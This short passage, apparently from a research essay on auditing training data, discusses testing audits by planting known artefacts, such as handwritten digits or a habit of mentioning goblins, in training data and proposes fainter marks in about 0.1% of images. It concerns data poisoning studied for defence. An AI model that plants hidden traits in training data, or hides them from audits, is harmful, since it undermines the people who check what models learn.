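An auditor can judge how far to trust an audit that finds nothing by planting a known artefact in the training data and checking whether the audit finds it. The experiment with handwritten digits was an easy test of this kind, because digits look nothing like photographs and made up ten of the 210 outputs. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of their training prompts, but to test the remedies, not the search. A more realistic test would use a faint mark in perhaps 0.1% of the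 training images.
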